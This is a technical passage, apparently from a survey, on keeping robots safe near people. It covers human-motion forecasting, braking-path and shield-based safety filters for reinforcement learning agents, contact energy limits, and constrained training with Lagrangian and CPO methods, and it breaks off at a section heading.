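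The results with real people were less favourable. Eighteen users steered the other vehicle by keyboard and were told to put safety first but try to beat the robot. The checked controller was again faster than the planner, but somewhat less safe. Inala and colleagues attribute this to the aggressive settings and suggest tuning them to data from real drivers. The assumption also fails, and the proof does not apply, if a person is looking at a phone, has their back to the robot or expects it to give way. The word "fault" in the method's name, "safety modulo fault", does not mean that the person is to blame.

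### Forecasts from a person's goals

The first two methods treat every movement within their limits alike, although a worker who reaches for a screw is much more likely to continue towards the screw than to swing round and grab the robot. A common way to express this is the noisily rational model:

P(u | x; β, g) = exp(β·Q(x, u; g)) / Σᵤ′ exp(β·Q(x, u′; g))

Q is a score for how well movement u serves goal g when the person is in state x. β controls how strongly the score affects which movement the person chooses. At β = 0, all movements are equally likely, while at a very large β the person almost always picks the one with the highest score.

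The weakness is a wrong list of goals. If the worker is heading somewhere that the list omits, a high β produces a narrow forecast in the wrong place. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, therefore treat β as a measure of how well the model fits the person at the moment. After each movement, the software updates the probability b of every combination of goal and β:

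b_new(β, g) ∝ P(u | x; β, g) · b_old(β, g)

Suppose a worker's hand is between a tray and the robot's gripper. It can move towards the tray, towards the gripper or away from both. A movement towards the worker's goal scores 0 and any other scores −1. The software considers two possible goals, the tray and the gripper, and two values of β, 0 and 3. It starts with all four combinations equally likely. With β = 3, the model gives a probability of 0.91 to a movement towards the goal and 0.045 to each of the others. With β = 0, each movement has a probability of one third. The hand first moves towards the tray, then pulls away from both.

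| | Start | After moving towards the tray | After pulling away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal is the tray | 50% | 77% | 57% |
| β = 3 (the model fits well) | 50% | 59% | 16% |
| Next movement is towards the tray | 41% | 65% | 42% |
| Next movement is towards the gripper | 41% | 19% | 29% |

The unexpected movement widens the forecast, so the arm has to leave more room. If the software had used only β = 3, the second movement would not have changed its probabilities, because pulling away is equally unlikely for both goals. It would still have given the tray a probability of 95% and a movement towards the gripper only 9%.

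Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map. The drone that updated β kept further from them than drones with a fixed high or low β, and arrived sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the drone's list, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster. When the map and the list were complete, updating made little difference.

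The drone could follow a path only if its estimated collision probability stayed at or below 1%. To compute quickly, the software uses the highest probability at any single moment as the estimate for the whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, because small risks at separate moments add up, but they argue that constant replanning makes up for it. They also assume that the person does not react to the robot, which is plausible for a small drone across a room but less so for a robot arm that hands over parts.

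Earlier versions were also slow because they had to consider every possible human position, so robots moved slowly while they waited for predictions. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. This produces 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times faster than an equivalent program on an ordinary processor, and a real robot used the forecasts to move among several people. Even with faster forecasts, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In their example, the route planner penalises a position only when its collision probability reaches 10%.

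*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the same idea to reachable sets. Its method updates the unsafe states while the robot runs, whereas earlier systems usually calculated them in advance for fixed values of β.

### Error margins from recorded data

Conformal prediction puts a statistical margin around any forecast, including one from a neural network that nobody can analyse. Engineers might record 99 handovers and note the largest distance between the predicted and actual hand positions in each. To cover 95% of future handovers, they sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th, because ⌈(99 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 95. If that error is 12 cm, there is at least a 95% probability that the hand will stay within 12 cm of its predicted position throughout the next handover.

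The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it requires the new handover to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that any order of the 100 would have been equally likely. The 95% is also an average, so in a shift of 500 handovers the hand could leave the margin 25 times, although most of these errors would not lead to a collision.

Exchangeability may not hold when people react to the robot. Once the engineers have their 12 cm margin, they may let the arm pass closer to the worker, who may then flinch or pull back in ways that the recordings don't contain. New recordings would give a new margin, which would change the arm's movements again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. The problem is worse if the arm is still learning, because each policy update can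 change how people behave.

If engineers can bound the change in behaviour, they can also bound the loss of coverage. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the old and new distributions of errors differ by at most 0.03, whatever the cause, coverage of 95% will fall no lower than 92%.

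Recent papers try to restore the guarantee in different ways. Adaptive conformal prediction, an older remedy, adjusts the margin as new data arrive. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) argues that this needs a long warm-up with real people before the guarantee holds. Its method simulates how a crowd would respond to the robot's plan, recalculates the margins and revises the plan. That avoids the warm-up, but the margins depend on how closely the simulated crowd matches a real one. The method in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* changes the robot's policy in steps and bounds how far each step can shift people's behaviour. It gives a guarantee for each episode and conditions under which the process converges. Engineers would still have to justify a limit on how strongly people respond, and a startled worker could exceed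 it.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) applies a related technique, conformal risk control, to safety constraints that describe the person and the robot together. This technique limits an expected loss, so engineers can count a large error as worse than a small one. Its guarantee also holds only on average, so it has the same weakness as a budget on average cost.

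### Models in which both sides react

Game theory can directly model a robot and a person who each have a goal and choose their movements in response to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither could do better by changing only their own movement. Lu and colleagues mention earlier robots that calculated such an equilibrium for everyone present and followed their own part of it. The calculation can be fast enough for real use, but people may not follow the assumed rules.

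An equilibrium does not guarantee safety. For example, the worker and the arm may both need the same slot in a parts rack. Going first is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and a collision is worth −10 to each. In one equilibrium the worker goes first, and in another the arm does. If the worker acts on the first and the arm on the second, both go and they collide. In a third equilibrium, each independently goes with probability 1/11, so they still collide with probability 1/121, or about 0.8%.

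The backup-action method is also game-theoretic, because it models a person who plans for the worst robot action they expect. It checks every human action in the backup set, so it doesn't need to choose an equilibrium. This makes it a better basis for a safety check, though an equilibrium is more useful for choosing movements that people find natural.

### The robot that cannot move

If the forecast covers every place the robot could go, the robot stops and stays stopped. This is often called the freezing robot problem. A robot that had to avoid all risk would have no acceptable path if the forecast gave some probability to almost every position. Fisac and colleagues describe the underlying conflict as between safety and liveness, the ability to keep making progress.

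Thumm and colleagues measured how much different safety rules slow a robot. They recorded six people doing five tasks at a bench, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and replayed the recordings to a simulated arm. An arm that stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base covered 6.8% of the path it would have covered without protection. Reachable sets raised this to 59.2%, because the arm stopped only when a person could reach it before it came to rest. When the arm could also touch people at safe energies, it covered 92.6%. The team recorded people working beside a stationary robot, but a trial with a moving one gave similar results (55.9% with reachable sets alone and 93.7% with safe contact also allowed).

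An average can hide tasks that the robot never finishes. In the simulations by Thumm and Althoff, about a quarter of the attempts to reach a random position ran out of time, mostly because a person was blocking the way. A better forecast cannot help when the worker is standing in front of the goal, so the robot has to wait, choose another task or ask the worker to move.

Stopping can also create a hazard. Inala and colleagues tested a vehicle whose backup action was to clear an intersection before braking. It took slightly longer to reach its goal than a version that could brake anywhere, but it never blocked the intersection.

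| Model | What it assumes about the person | What it guarantees | How much it slows the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable set | Speed stays under a limit, and sensors see the person within a known error | No contact with a moving robot, or only contact at safe energies | Heavily near people, unless slow contact is acceptable |
| Backup action | Brakes when necessary and expects the robot to brake | No collision while both assumptions hold | Little in simulated driving |
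| Noisily rational, with updated β | Acts on listed goals or less predictably, and ignores the robot | An estimated collision probability below a threshold | Mainly when behaviour is unexpected |
| Conformal margin | Behaves as in the recordings, or within a bounded change | Average coverage at a chosen rate | In proportion to past errors |
| Nash equilibrium | Has known goals and plays the same equilibrium | No collision guarantee by itself | Little if people cooperate |

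The speed effects come from different robots and tasks, so they do not give a strict ranking. For an arm beside a worker, it is probably sensible to use two models over different periods. A reachable set can cover the few tenths of a second that the arm needs to stop, when the set is still small and an error could injure somebody. Forecasts of the worker's goals can then guide the arm's route over the next few seconds. If a forecast is wrong, the arm may have to stop and lose time, but the worker's protection still depends on the reachable set.

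## Safety filters that replace dangerous actions

A forecast of where the worker's hand could go protects the worker only if the control system acts on it. A safety filter between the agent and the motors does this by replacing actions it classifies as unsafe.

### A braking path for every moment

Thumm and Althoff built a filter of this kind for a simulated arm with six joints. The agent and the filter run at very different rates. Every 200 milliseconds, the agent proposes a target angle for each joint, at most 0.4 radians (23 degrees) from the present one. Every 4 milliseconds, the filter decides whether the arm may continue towards that target:

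1. It takes the next 4 milliseconds of the planned path and adds a braking path that brings the arm to rest.
2. It calculates the space that the arm would sweep through until it came to rest, and the space that the worker could occupy in the same period.
3. It checks whether the two spaces overlap at any time before the arm is at rest.
4. If they do not overlap, the arm carries out the planned 4 milliseconds and the filter keeps the new braking path in reserve. If they do, the arm follows the braking path that the filter kept from the previous cycle.

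The filter does these calculations one cycle ahead, while the arm is moving through the previous segment. The arm brakes along the planned route, so it stays on course and can speed up again as soon as a new check succeeds.

Hard braking makes the filter less restrictive. In normal motion, a joint accelerates at no more than 2 rad/s², which is gentle on the robot, but it may brake at up to the manufacturer's limit of 10 rad/s². A joint turning at its top speed of 2 rad/s can then stop in about 0.23 seconds instead of 1.1. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers about 45 cm in the shorter time and more than 2 m in the longer one.

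Frequent checks help for the same reason. If the filter checked only once per action, it would have to confirm that the robot would be safe for the full 200 milliseconds of the action as well as the braking time. The hand could travel another 40 cm in those 200 milliseconds. In their paper on *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing learning robots, Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) warn that a single check per action would greatly restrict the robot's behaviour.

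### The proof by induction

The filter checks only a fraction of a second ahead, but its guarantee holds indefinitely. The proof shows that at the start of every cycle k, the arm has a braking path bₖ that brings it to rest before anyone can touch it.

- **Start.** The arm is at rest, so b₀ consists of staying still.
- **If the check succeeds in cycle k.** The arm carries out the planned segment, which the filter has found to be safe. It begins cycle k + 1 with the new braking path that was part of the same check.
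- **If the check fails in cycle k.** The arm carries out the first 4 milliseconds of bₖ. The rest of bₖ then serves as bₖ₊₁.

The rest of bₖ is still safe in the next cycle because the filter checked all of it against every movement the worker could make before the arm stopped. A newer measurement of the hand can only reduce that set of movements, as long as the speed limit and the stated measurement error are correct.

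The argument does not depend on the policy. It holds for a trained network, an untrained one or a random number generator, so the filter can protect people during exploration. Thumm and Althoff had their agent choose its first 5,000 actions at random.

The proof defines a stopped arm as safe, even if a person walks into it. It also assumes that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s, that the sensors locate every body joint to within a known error, and that the arm follows its planned path exactly.

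### What the agent learned behind the filter

Thumm and Althoff trained one agent with the filter and one without it. Each agent had up to 6,000 attempts of at most 100 actions (20 seconds). The simulated person's movements came from a recording of somebody walking up to a table and using a wrench. The software varied the person's position by up to 20 cm and the starting time by up to a second.

In the first task, the arm had to reach a random position. The unfiltered agent had a dangerous collision in about 20% of its attempts, while the filtered agent had none. Both reached the goal in about 65% of attempts by the end of training, although the unfiltered agent learned slightly faster. About 10% of the filtered agent's attempts ended when the recorded person walked into the stationary arm.

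In the second task, the shortest path led through the person, so the arm had to go round them or wait. The unfiltered agent collided in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about 25% during the second half. Only the filtered agent learned to reach the goal.

A likely explanation is that a collision ended the attempt, so the unfiltered agent rarely experienced what lay beyond the person. With the filter, the arm stopped, the attempt continued and the agent could find a way round. The reward may also have contributed. The agent lost one point for every step before it reached the goal, so it could lose fewer points by colliding early than by taking a long detour. But Thumm and Althoff tried a large penalty for collisions, and it did not help.

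The proof rules out dangerous collisions, so there would probably be none with other recordings either. The learning results are less certain because they come from a single recording of a person who never reacted to the arm.

Agents in *Human-Robot Gym* had a wider range of tasks, and the filter ran 25 checks for each action. A filter can keep an incompetent agent from hitting people, but the agent still has to learn the task. The agents learned to reach positions and to pick up and place objects. They picked up and placed objects with nearly 100% success when they received an extra reward for imitating an expert. They did less well at lifting an object with a person and at handing one over. They failed to learn to take an object from a person or to stack blocks with a person, even after three million actions, which would take about a week of continuous motion.

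For handovers, which involve contact, the filter in *Human-Robot Gym* slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before it can touch anyone. At that speed, an arm with a reflected mass of 4.26 kg has about 0.00005 J of kinetic energy, several thousand times less than the blunt-contact limit for a hand.

### Allowing limited contact

The SARA shield, by Thumm and colleagues, comes much closer to the contact limits. It uses the same cycle of planned segments and braking paths, but it accepts a path with a possible contact if the arm would have little enough energy at that moment. For each part of the arm and each part of the body, the check is

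safe = no contact, or (free contact and T < T_free), or (possible clamping and T < T_clamp)

where T is the arm's effective kinetic energy at that point, and T_free and T_clamp are the limits for free and clamped contact.

The filter therefore has to find out whether the arm could trap somebody. An arm can trap a hand against the bench only if three conditions hold during the same short interval:

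- the hand could reach the surface of the bench,
- the gap between the arm and the bench could be no wider than the hand, and
- some point on the arm is moving towards the bench.

If the filter can rule out any of these, it treats the contact as free. It similarly checks for a hand between two segments of the arm. It assumes a width for each body part that 95% of people do not exceed, so someone has to tell the system when an unusually large person works next to the robot. If both hands could be in the gap, one on top of the other, the filter adds their widths and applies the stricter energy limit.

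Thumm and colleagues compared other methods on the 30 bench recordings described earlier. The percentages are again the share of the unprotected robot's path that each method covered, here with a blunt tool.

| Method | Path covered | Proof under the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment | 59.2% | Yes |
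| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

Most of the gain over stopping comes from allowing slow contact, and the check for clamping adds another 10 percentage points. With sharp tools, the full method still covered 92.5%, because most of the possible contacts did not involve clamping. A speed cap of 0.25 m/s does not rule out injuries from sharp tools, and the two methods that used one were also slower than the SARA shield, so the stronger guarantee did not reduce speed in this comparison.

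The team also tested the contacts on a real robot. For clamping, the robot pressed four tool shapes against a certified measuring device set to imitate five body parts, five times for each combination. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its force limit. But the team entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so these tests checked the energy limit but not whether the cameras would find a person.

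In tests of free contact, the robot struck a pendulum 145 times, with masses between about 1.1 and 6.1 kg and five energy limits. The pendulum never rose high enough to exceed the limit, so the robot transferred less energy than the limit allowed. This is weaker evidence about the robot's own energy, because a collision can leave some of that energy in the robot or turn it into heat. At higher speeds, the pendulum received much less energy than expected, and Thumm and colleagues suggest that the collisions may not have been elastic.

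### Filters computed from a rule

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the term "shield" to reinforcement learning in 2018. In their method, engineers write a safety rule in formal logic, such as "the arm must never be moving when the hand reaches it". They also describe every state the system could enter after each action. A computer then works backwards from the forbidden states. If F(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow action a in state s, the calculation is

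W₀ = all states that obey the rule

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : for some action a, every state in F(s, a) is in Wₖ }

Each round removes states from which the system could no longer avoid a violation. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set W contains every state from which the rule can hold forever. The filter passes an action if F(s, a) lies entirely within W.

Suppose distance along the bench is measured in 10 cm cells. In each time step, the hand may come one cell closer. The arm can approach at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can change its speed by only one cell per step. Once the arm is moving at speed 2, it needs a gap of at least three cells to stop safely. In the next step it slows to speed 1 while the gap shrinks by up to two cells, leaving one, and in the step after that it stops. A step at speed 2 can shrink the gap by three cells, so the filter allows one only when the gap is at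 least six. If the agent selects speed 2 at a gap of five, the filter blocks it, although a collision is still more than one step away.

The guarantee is a worst-case proof without a time limit, as strong as Thumm and Althoff's, but the computer has to consider every state in advance. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, and with only 100 possible values for each, there are 10²⁴ states, not counting the worker. Designers therefore apply this method to simplified models and have to show that the simplification leaves out nothing dangerous. The braking-path filter avoids this problem by checking only the path the arm is about to take.

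### Filters based on a safety value

Instead of sorting states into safe and unsafe, a filter can calculate how much room for error each state leaves. Let m(s) be the present safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest person minus a required minimum. The safety Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the smallest margin that will occur from then on if the robot acts as safely as possible:

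V(s) = min{ m(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

If the arm's margin is 0.30 m now and would fall to a minimum of 0.15 m if it brakes or −0.05 m if it continues, then V(s) = min{0.30, max(0.15, −0.05)} = 0.15 m. The state is safe, but the filter has to replace "continue" with "brake". To account for every movement the worker could make, engineers replace V(s′) with its minimum over those movements.

An ordinary value function in reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so many good moments can make up for one collision. The minimum in the safety Bellman equation does not allow this. But it also makes the equation difficult to solve by trial and error, because it can have more than one solution. In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues published a discounted version with a single solution, which standard learning algorithms can approximate:

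V(s) = (1 − γ)·m(s) + γ·min{ m(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The discount makes the value slightly too high. With γ = 0.99, a present margin of 0.30 m and a best future value of −0.001 m, the computed value is about +0.002 m, so a state that leads to a violation appears safe. Researchers can reduce this error by raising γ towards 1 during training.

A neural network's error is harder to control than a grid's. If a computer solves the equation on a fine enough grid and accounts for the gaps between grid points, the result can support a worst-case proof, but the same problem of size limits this method to systems with few variables. A neural network can handle many more, but it only estimates V, and it may be wrong in the rare states where the worker needs protection. A filter that relies on this estimate has no proof of safety unless engineers verify the network separately. The estimate can still help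 steer the agent away from danger early, with a verified braking path as a backup.

Control barrier functions work on a similar principle but need no search through future states when the robot is running. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive in safe states and require it to fall no faster than a set rate. The filter then picks the command u closest to the agent's command:

minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

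Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it must approach it, so h never becomes negative.

For example, let h = d − 0.2 m, where d is the distance between the arm and the hand, and let α be 2 per second. If the hand is still and d is 0.6 m, the arm may approach at 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 m/s. If the hand approaches at 0.5 m/s, the arm may move at only 0.3 m/s. If the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the formula requires the arm to retreat at 0.8 m/s. An arm bolted to the bench may have no room to retreat, in which case no command satisfies the condition.

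The guarantee again covers the worst case, but only if every safe state has a permitted command that satisfies the condition. The simple h in the example doesn't meet this requirement, and it also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. A better h would include the braking distance and require only that the arm stop in time. Finding a valid h for a full arm near a moving person is usually the hardest part of the method.

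### Filters that accept a small risk

A filter that blocks any action with some chance of causing a violation can block almost every action. If a gripper drops one part in a million, such a filter would not let the arm carry anything heavy above the worker's foot. Probabilistic shields allow such actions if the risk is small enough.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a tool that calculates the risk of each action in advance:

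risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P_min(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P_min(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from there. The filter allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If every action exceeds the threshold, the filter allows only the least risky ones. Engineers can also have the tool treat the worker as an opponent who always makes the most dangerous movement, which gives a bound on the risk that does not depend on guessing the worker's habits.

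The threshold applies to one decision at a time, so small risks can accumulate, as they do under any per-step bound. The calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the risky action, but nothing forces it to. With the 5% threshold in Pranger and Könighofer's example, a new 5% risk at each of 15 steps could bring the total to about 54%. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show the same problem in a related design that compares an action's risk with that of the safest alternative. The agent can exceed the overall limit through a series of individually acceptable actions.

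Heck and colleagues also prove that no filter of the usual kind can keep the total risk within a limit and still leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the worker is equally likely to reach out with the left or the right hand. On either side, a fast handover has a 2% risk of injury and a slow one has none. A policy that is fast on only one side has a total risk of 1%, which is within the limit, but a policy that is fast on both sides has a total risk of 2%. When the worker reaches out with the left hand and the agent proposes a fast handover, the filter's decision cannot depend on what the agent would have done on the right. Allowing fast handovers on both sides may therefore break the limit, while blocking them on either side interferes with a safe policy.

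They therefore propose several compromises. An optimistic filter assumes that the agent would have acted safely in every other situation, and intervenes only when the risk along the observed path exceeds the limit. It blocked few actions in their experiments, but its safety guarantee is weak. A pessimistic filter assumes the worst about the other situations, and permitted no more actions than a filter that accepts no risk. Another filter starts out safe and permits further actions as it encounters new situations, without ever exceeding the limit. It was much less restrictive than the pessimistic filter, but may need records of very many situations.

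Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the dilemma by giving the agent a risk budget that it has to divide in advance. If its current budget is y, it chooses an action together with a budget v(s′) for each possible next state, and the filter requires that

worst-case expected value of v(s′) ≤ y

In the handover example, the agent could assign a budget of 2% to the left side and 0% to the right, since the average is 1%. It would then have to move slowly on the right. The filter permits only safe policies, and the agent can follow any safe policy if it divides the budget suitably. This does not contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues, because their filters do not receive a budget division from the agent.

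The method can also be used when the probabilities are unknown. The software calculates a range for each probability from recorded transitions and assumes the worst value within it. If the ranges are correct with 99% confidence and the budget is 1%, the overall chance of a violation is at most about 2%. But this calculation assumes that the true probabilities stay the same, and they may change as a worker gets used to the arm or becomes tired. A worst-case check over the next fraction of a second is therefore safer for preventing blows from the arm itself. Probabilistic filters are more useful for hazards that no available action can exclude, such as a dropped part.

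### How a filter changes what the agent learns

A filter can correct the agent in three ways, which *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) calls masking, replacement and projection. The agent needs correcting if, for instance, it chooses to move at 1 m/s when only speeds up to 0.4 m/s are safe.

| Method | What happens | What the filter has to calculate |
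|---|---|---|
| Masking | The agent can choose only from speeds up to 0.4 m/s | All safe actions |
| Replacement | The arm brakes or takes another safe action | One safe action |
| Projection | The arm moves at 0.4 m/s | The closest safe action |

Masking gives the agent the clearest information, because the agent always carries out the action it chose. But masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions, and calculating the full set of safe actions can be slow. Projection changes the agent's chosen action the least. Thumm and Althoff object that projection is formally correct only if the computer finds an exact solution in time, and that safety conditions for unknown human movements are hard to write in the form it needs. Jin and colleagues say replacement is often the easiest to implement, and report that it performed best in a recent benchmark.

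With replacement and projection, engineers also have to decide which action the agent should learn from. If the training data contain the agent's own proposal, as in Thumm and Althoff's work, the agent learns what happens when it proposes that action with the filter present. It may then learn that rushing towards the worker is harmless, because the arm always stops. That is true only with the filter in place, so it would be dangerous to remove the filter after training.

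If the data contain the action the arm carried out, the agent learns how the arm really moves. But it gets no information about the action it proposed, so it may keep proposing that action. Some designers add a small penalty for each intervention to discourage this. A penalty that is too large can teach the agent to avoid people altogether, which makes handovers impossible.

Frequent interventions are a problem even when each one is safe. Jin and colleagues note that a robot may oscillate at the edge of the safe region, as the agent steers it outward and the filter steers it back, or get stuck and never finish its task. An arm that repeatedly jerks to a halt beside the worker may also frighten them.

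Engineers can reduce interventions by choosing better replacements. In the method by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent can rank several actions, and the filter picks the highest-ranked safe one. Pranger and Könighofer's tool can select the safe action with the highest expected reward. Jin and colleagues' method looks several steps ahead. If the agent's plan would lead to an unsafe action within those steps, the software simulates the outcome with the filter's corrections and updates the agent's estimates for nearby states. The agent can then change course early, before the filter has to intervene.

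In grid-world experiments, simulating a few steps ahead was often enough for the agent to find the best path, including when an obstacle had moved since training. The safety guarantee does not depend on this look-ahead, because the filter still checks the final action. The claim that the agent finds the best path assumes a static environment, so it would not apply to a robot arm beside a moving worker.

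### Where the assumptions can fail

A real arm never follows its planned path exactly. Thumm and Althoff left this error out of their proof, but Thumm and colleagues later included a limit on it and enlarged the space the arm was predicted to occupy to match. The limit has to hold for everything the arm might carry. If engineers measured the braking path with an empty gripper, an arm holding a heavy part may take longer to stop and so end up outside the space that the filter checked.

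Delays have a similar effect. If the cameras report the hand's position 100 milliseconds late, a hand moving at 2 m/s may be 20 cm from where it appears to be. The filter can allow for a known delay by enlarging the reachable set. But if the network occasionally increases the delay to 300 milliseconds, the hand could be 40 cm farther away than the filter allows for.

The calculation time is easier to handle. A check took 0.5 milliseconds on average in Thumm and Althoff's system, well under the 4 milliseconds available, but the average doesn't show how long the slowest check took. A simple remedy is for the software to treat a late answer as a failed check, so that the arm brakes along its reserve path.

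The proof also requires the sensors to see the whole person. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in a laboratory, where the cameras had a good view. At a crowded bench, the filter would have to treat any space hidden from the sensors as occupied. Otherwise, it could approve an unsafe action because the sensors missed part of the person.

Finally, a filter protects people only from hazards in its model. If it models only the distance between the arm and the worker, it may allow the arm to fling a screw across the bench. Learning could make such gaps matter more, because the agent searches for any high-reward behaviour that the filter permits.

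### When stopping is unsafe

The induction proof requires a failsafe action that ends in a state where the machine can stay without harming anyone. For an arm bolted to a bench, this action is usually a full stop, but an arm that stops after trapping a hand may keep pressing on it. In their clamping tests, Thumm and colleagues therefore added a separate reaction, triggered by a force sensor, that responded within 100 milliseconds to limit the sustained force.

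A robot that balances on two legs would fall over if its motors switched off, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that when somebody presses the emergency stop on an earlier model from the company, the motors keep their power until the robot can halt gently without falling.

In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a new version of its humanoid robot designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The company's announcement, quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), describes the robot as watching for people and "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". The company's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the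 response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. In the company's video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

Sitting down is a sensible failsafe action for such a machine. Once the robot is low and stable, it no longer needs to balance, so it can stay there even if it loses power. Standing still is a weaker choice because the motors, sensors and software must all keep working. The company's approach therefore resembles the last step of a braking path, although a description of the robot's behaviour does not prove that it always sits down in time.

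A proof would have to cover the whole movement. As the robot lowers itself, its knees, its arms and any load it carries, which can weigh up to 50 pounds (23 kg), move through space that a person may enter. The filter would have to check that space against the person's reachable set and confirm that the floor is flat and clear enough for the robot to sit on. The proof would also have to hold when the movement starts at any phase of a step, including when one foot is in the air.

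The time the robot needs to sit down determines how far away it has to detect people. If sitting down took two seconds, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m in that time. A worker who came round a corner 1.5 m away could reach the robot in less than a second, while it was still sitting down. To keep the guarantee, the robot would have to treat the hidden space behind the corner as occupied, and sit down or turn away before anybody appeared.

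## Training an agent to avoid harm, and what training cannot guarantee

A safety filter corrects the arm's movements without changing the agent's goal. Training can change that goal so that the agent prefers movements that keep clear of people, and the filter rarely has to correct it. Training matters even more where nobody knows how to write a filter, as with a chatbot whose replies can harm its users.

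### Why a penalty for contact is not enough

The simplest method is to subtract points from the reward whenever the arm touches the worker. Suppose the arm gains 2 points per handover if it takes a shortcut past the worker's forearm. The shortcut has a 1% risk of a contact, which costs 100 points. On average, it is worth

2 − 0.01 × 100 = +1 point

so an agent that maximises its expected return takes the shortcut every time.

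With any penalty above 200 points, this shortcut would lower the agent's expected reward. But another shortcut with the same gain and a 0.1% risk would need a penalty above 2,000, and no finite penalty deters every small risk. Very large penalties can also teach the agent to avoid people altogether.

The agent also has to touch people before it can learn the penalty for contact. If it tries the shortcut 100 times, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it touches nobody, and it will then value the shortcut at the full 2 points. An agent controlling a real arm can correct this estimate only by touching somebody.

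### A budget for contacts

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and the harm apart. With c(s, a) as the cost, here the number of contacts, and d as the budget, the agent has to

maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γ_rᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γ_cᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The discount factor for harm, γ_c, can differ from the one for reward, γ_r. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) note in *PROSH* that designers often set γ_c closer to 1 than γ_r, so that later harm is discounted less than later reward.

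With a budget, engineers can state a contact rate directly instead of guessing which penalty would produce it. But they must still choose a rate, and any rate above zero permits contacts. If each handover is one episode, a budget of 0.01 allows the shortcut every time, which leads to an average of five contacts in a day of 500 handovers. If the budget is 0.004, the best permitted policy takes the shortcut at random in 40% of handovers, which leads to an average of two contacts a day.

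Most algorithms solve this problem with a Lagrangian, which turns the budget back into a penalty:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the number of points the agent loses per contact. The software adjusts it after each round of training:

λ_new = max{ 0, λ + η·(J_C(π) − d) }

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls when it stays below it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a common version, PPO-Lagrangian, which alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier.

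Suppose the budget is 0.004, the starting multiplier is 100, η is 1,000, and the agent adapts fully to each new multiplier. The agent takes the shortcut as long as λ is below 200, so each round has a contact rate of 0.01 and raises λ by 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.004) = 6. λ therefore passes 200 after 17 rounds. If a round consists of 500 handovers, the arm touches the worker about 85 times before the agent stops taking the shortcut.

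After that, λ falls by 4 per round until the shortcut is worthwhile again. Over many rounds the average contact rate settles at 0.004, but in any round with the shortcut the rate is 0.01, two and a half times the budget. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, so the swings are less abrupt. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that Lagrangian methods can achieve good trade-offs after enough tuning, but find that the methods cannot guarantee safety at any point.

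In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the policy within the budget at every update. The algorithm uses recent data to predict how a change to the policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost fits the budget. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, within a "trust region", because the predictions are only reliable there. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues object that the accuracy of the resulting bound depends heavily on the size of this region, and that even late in training no update is formally guaranteed to be safe.

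### Staying safe while the agent is still learning

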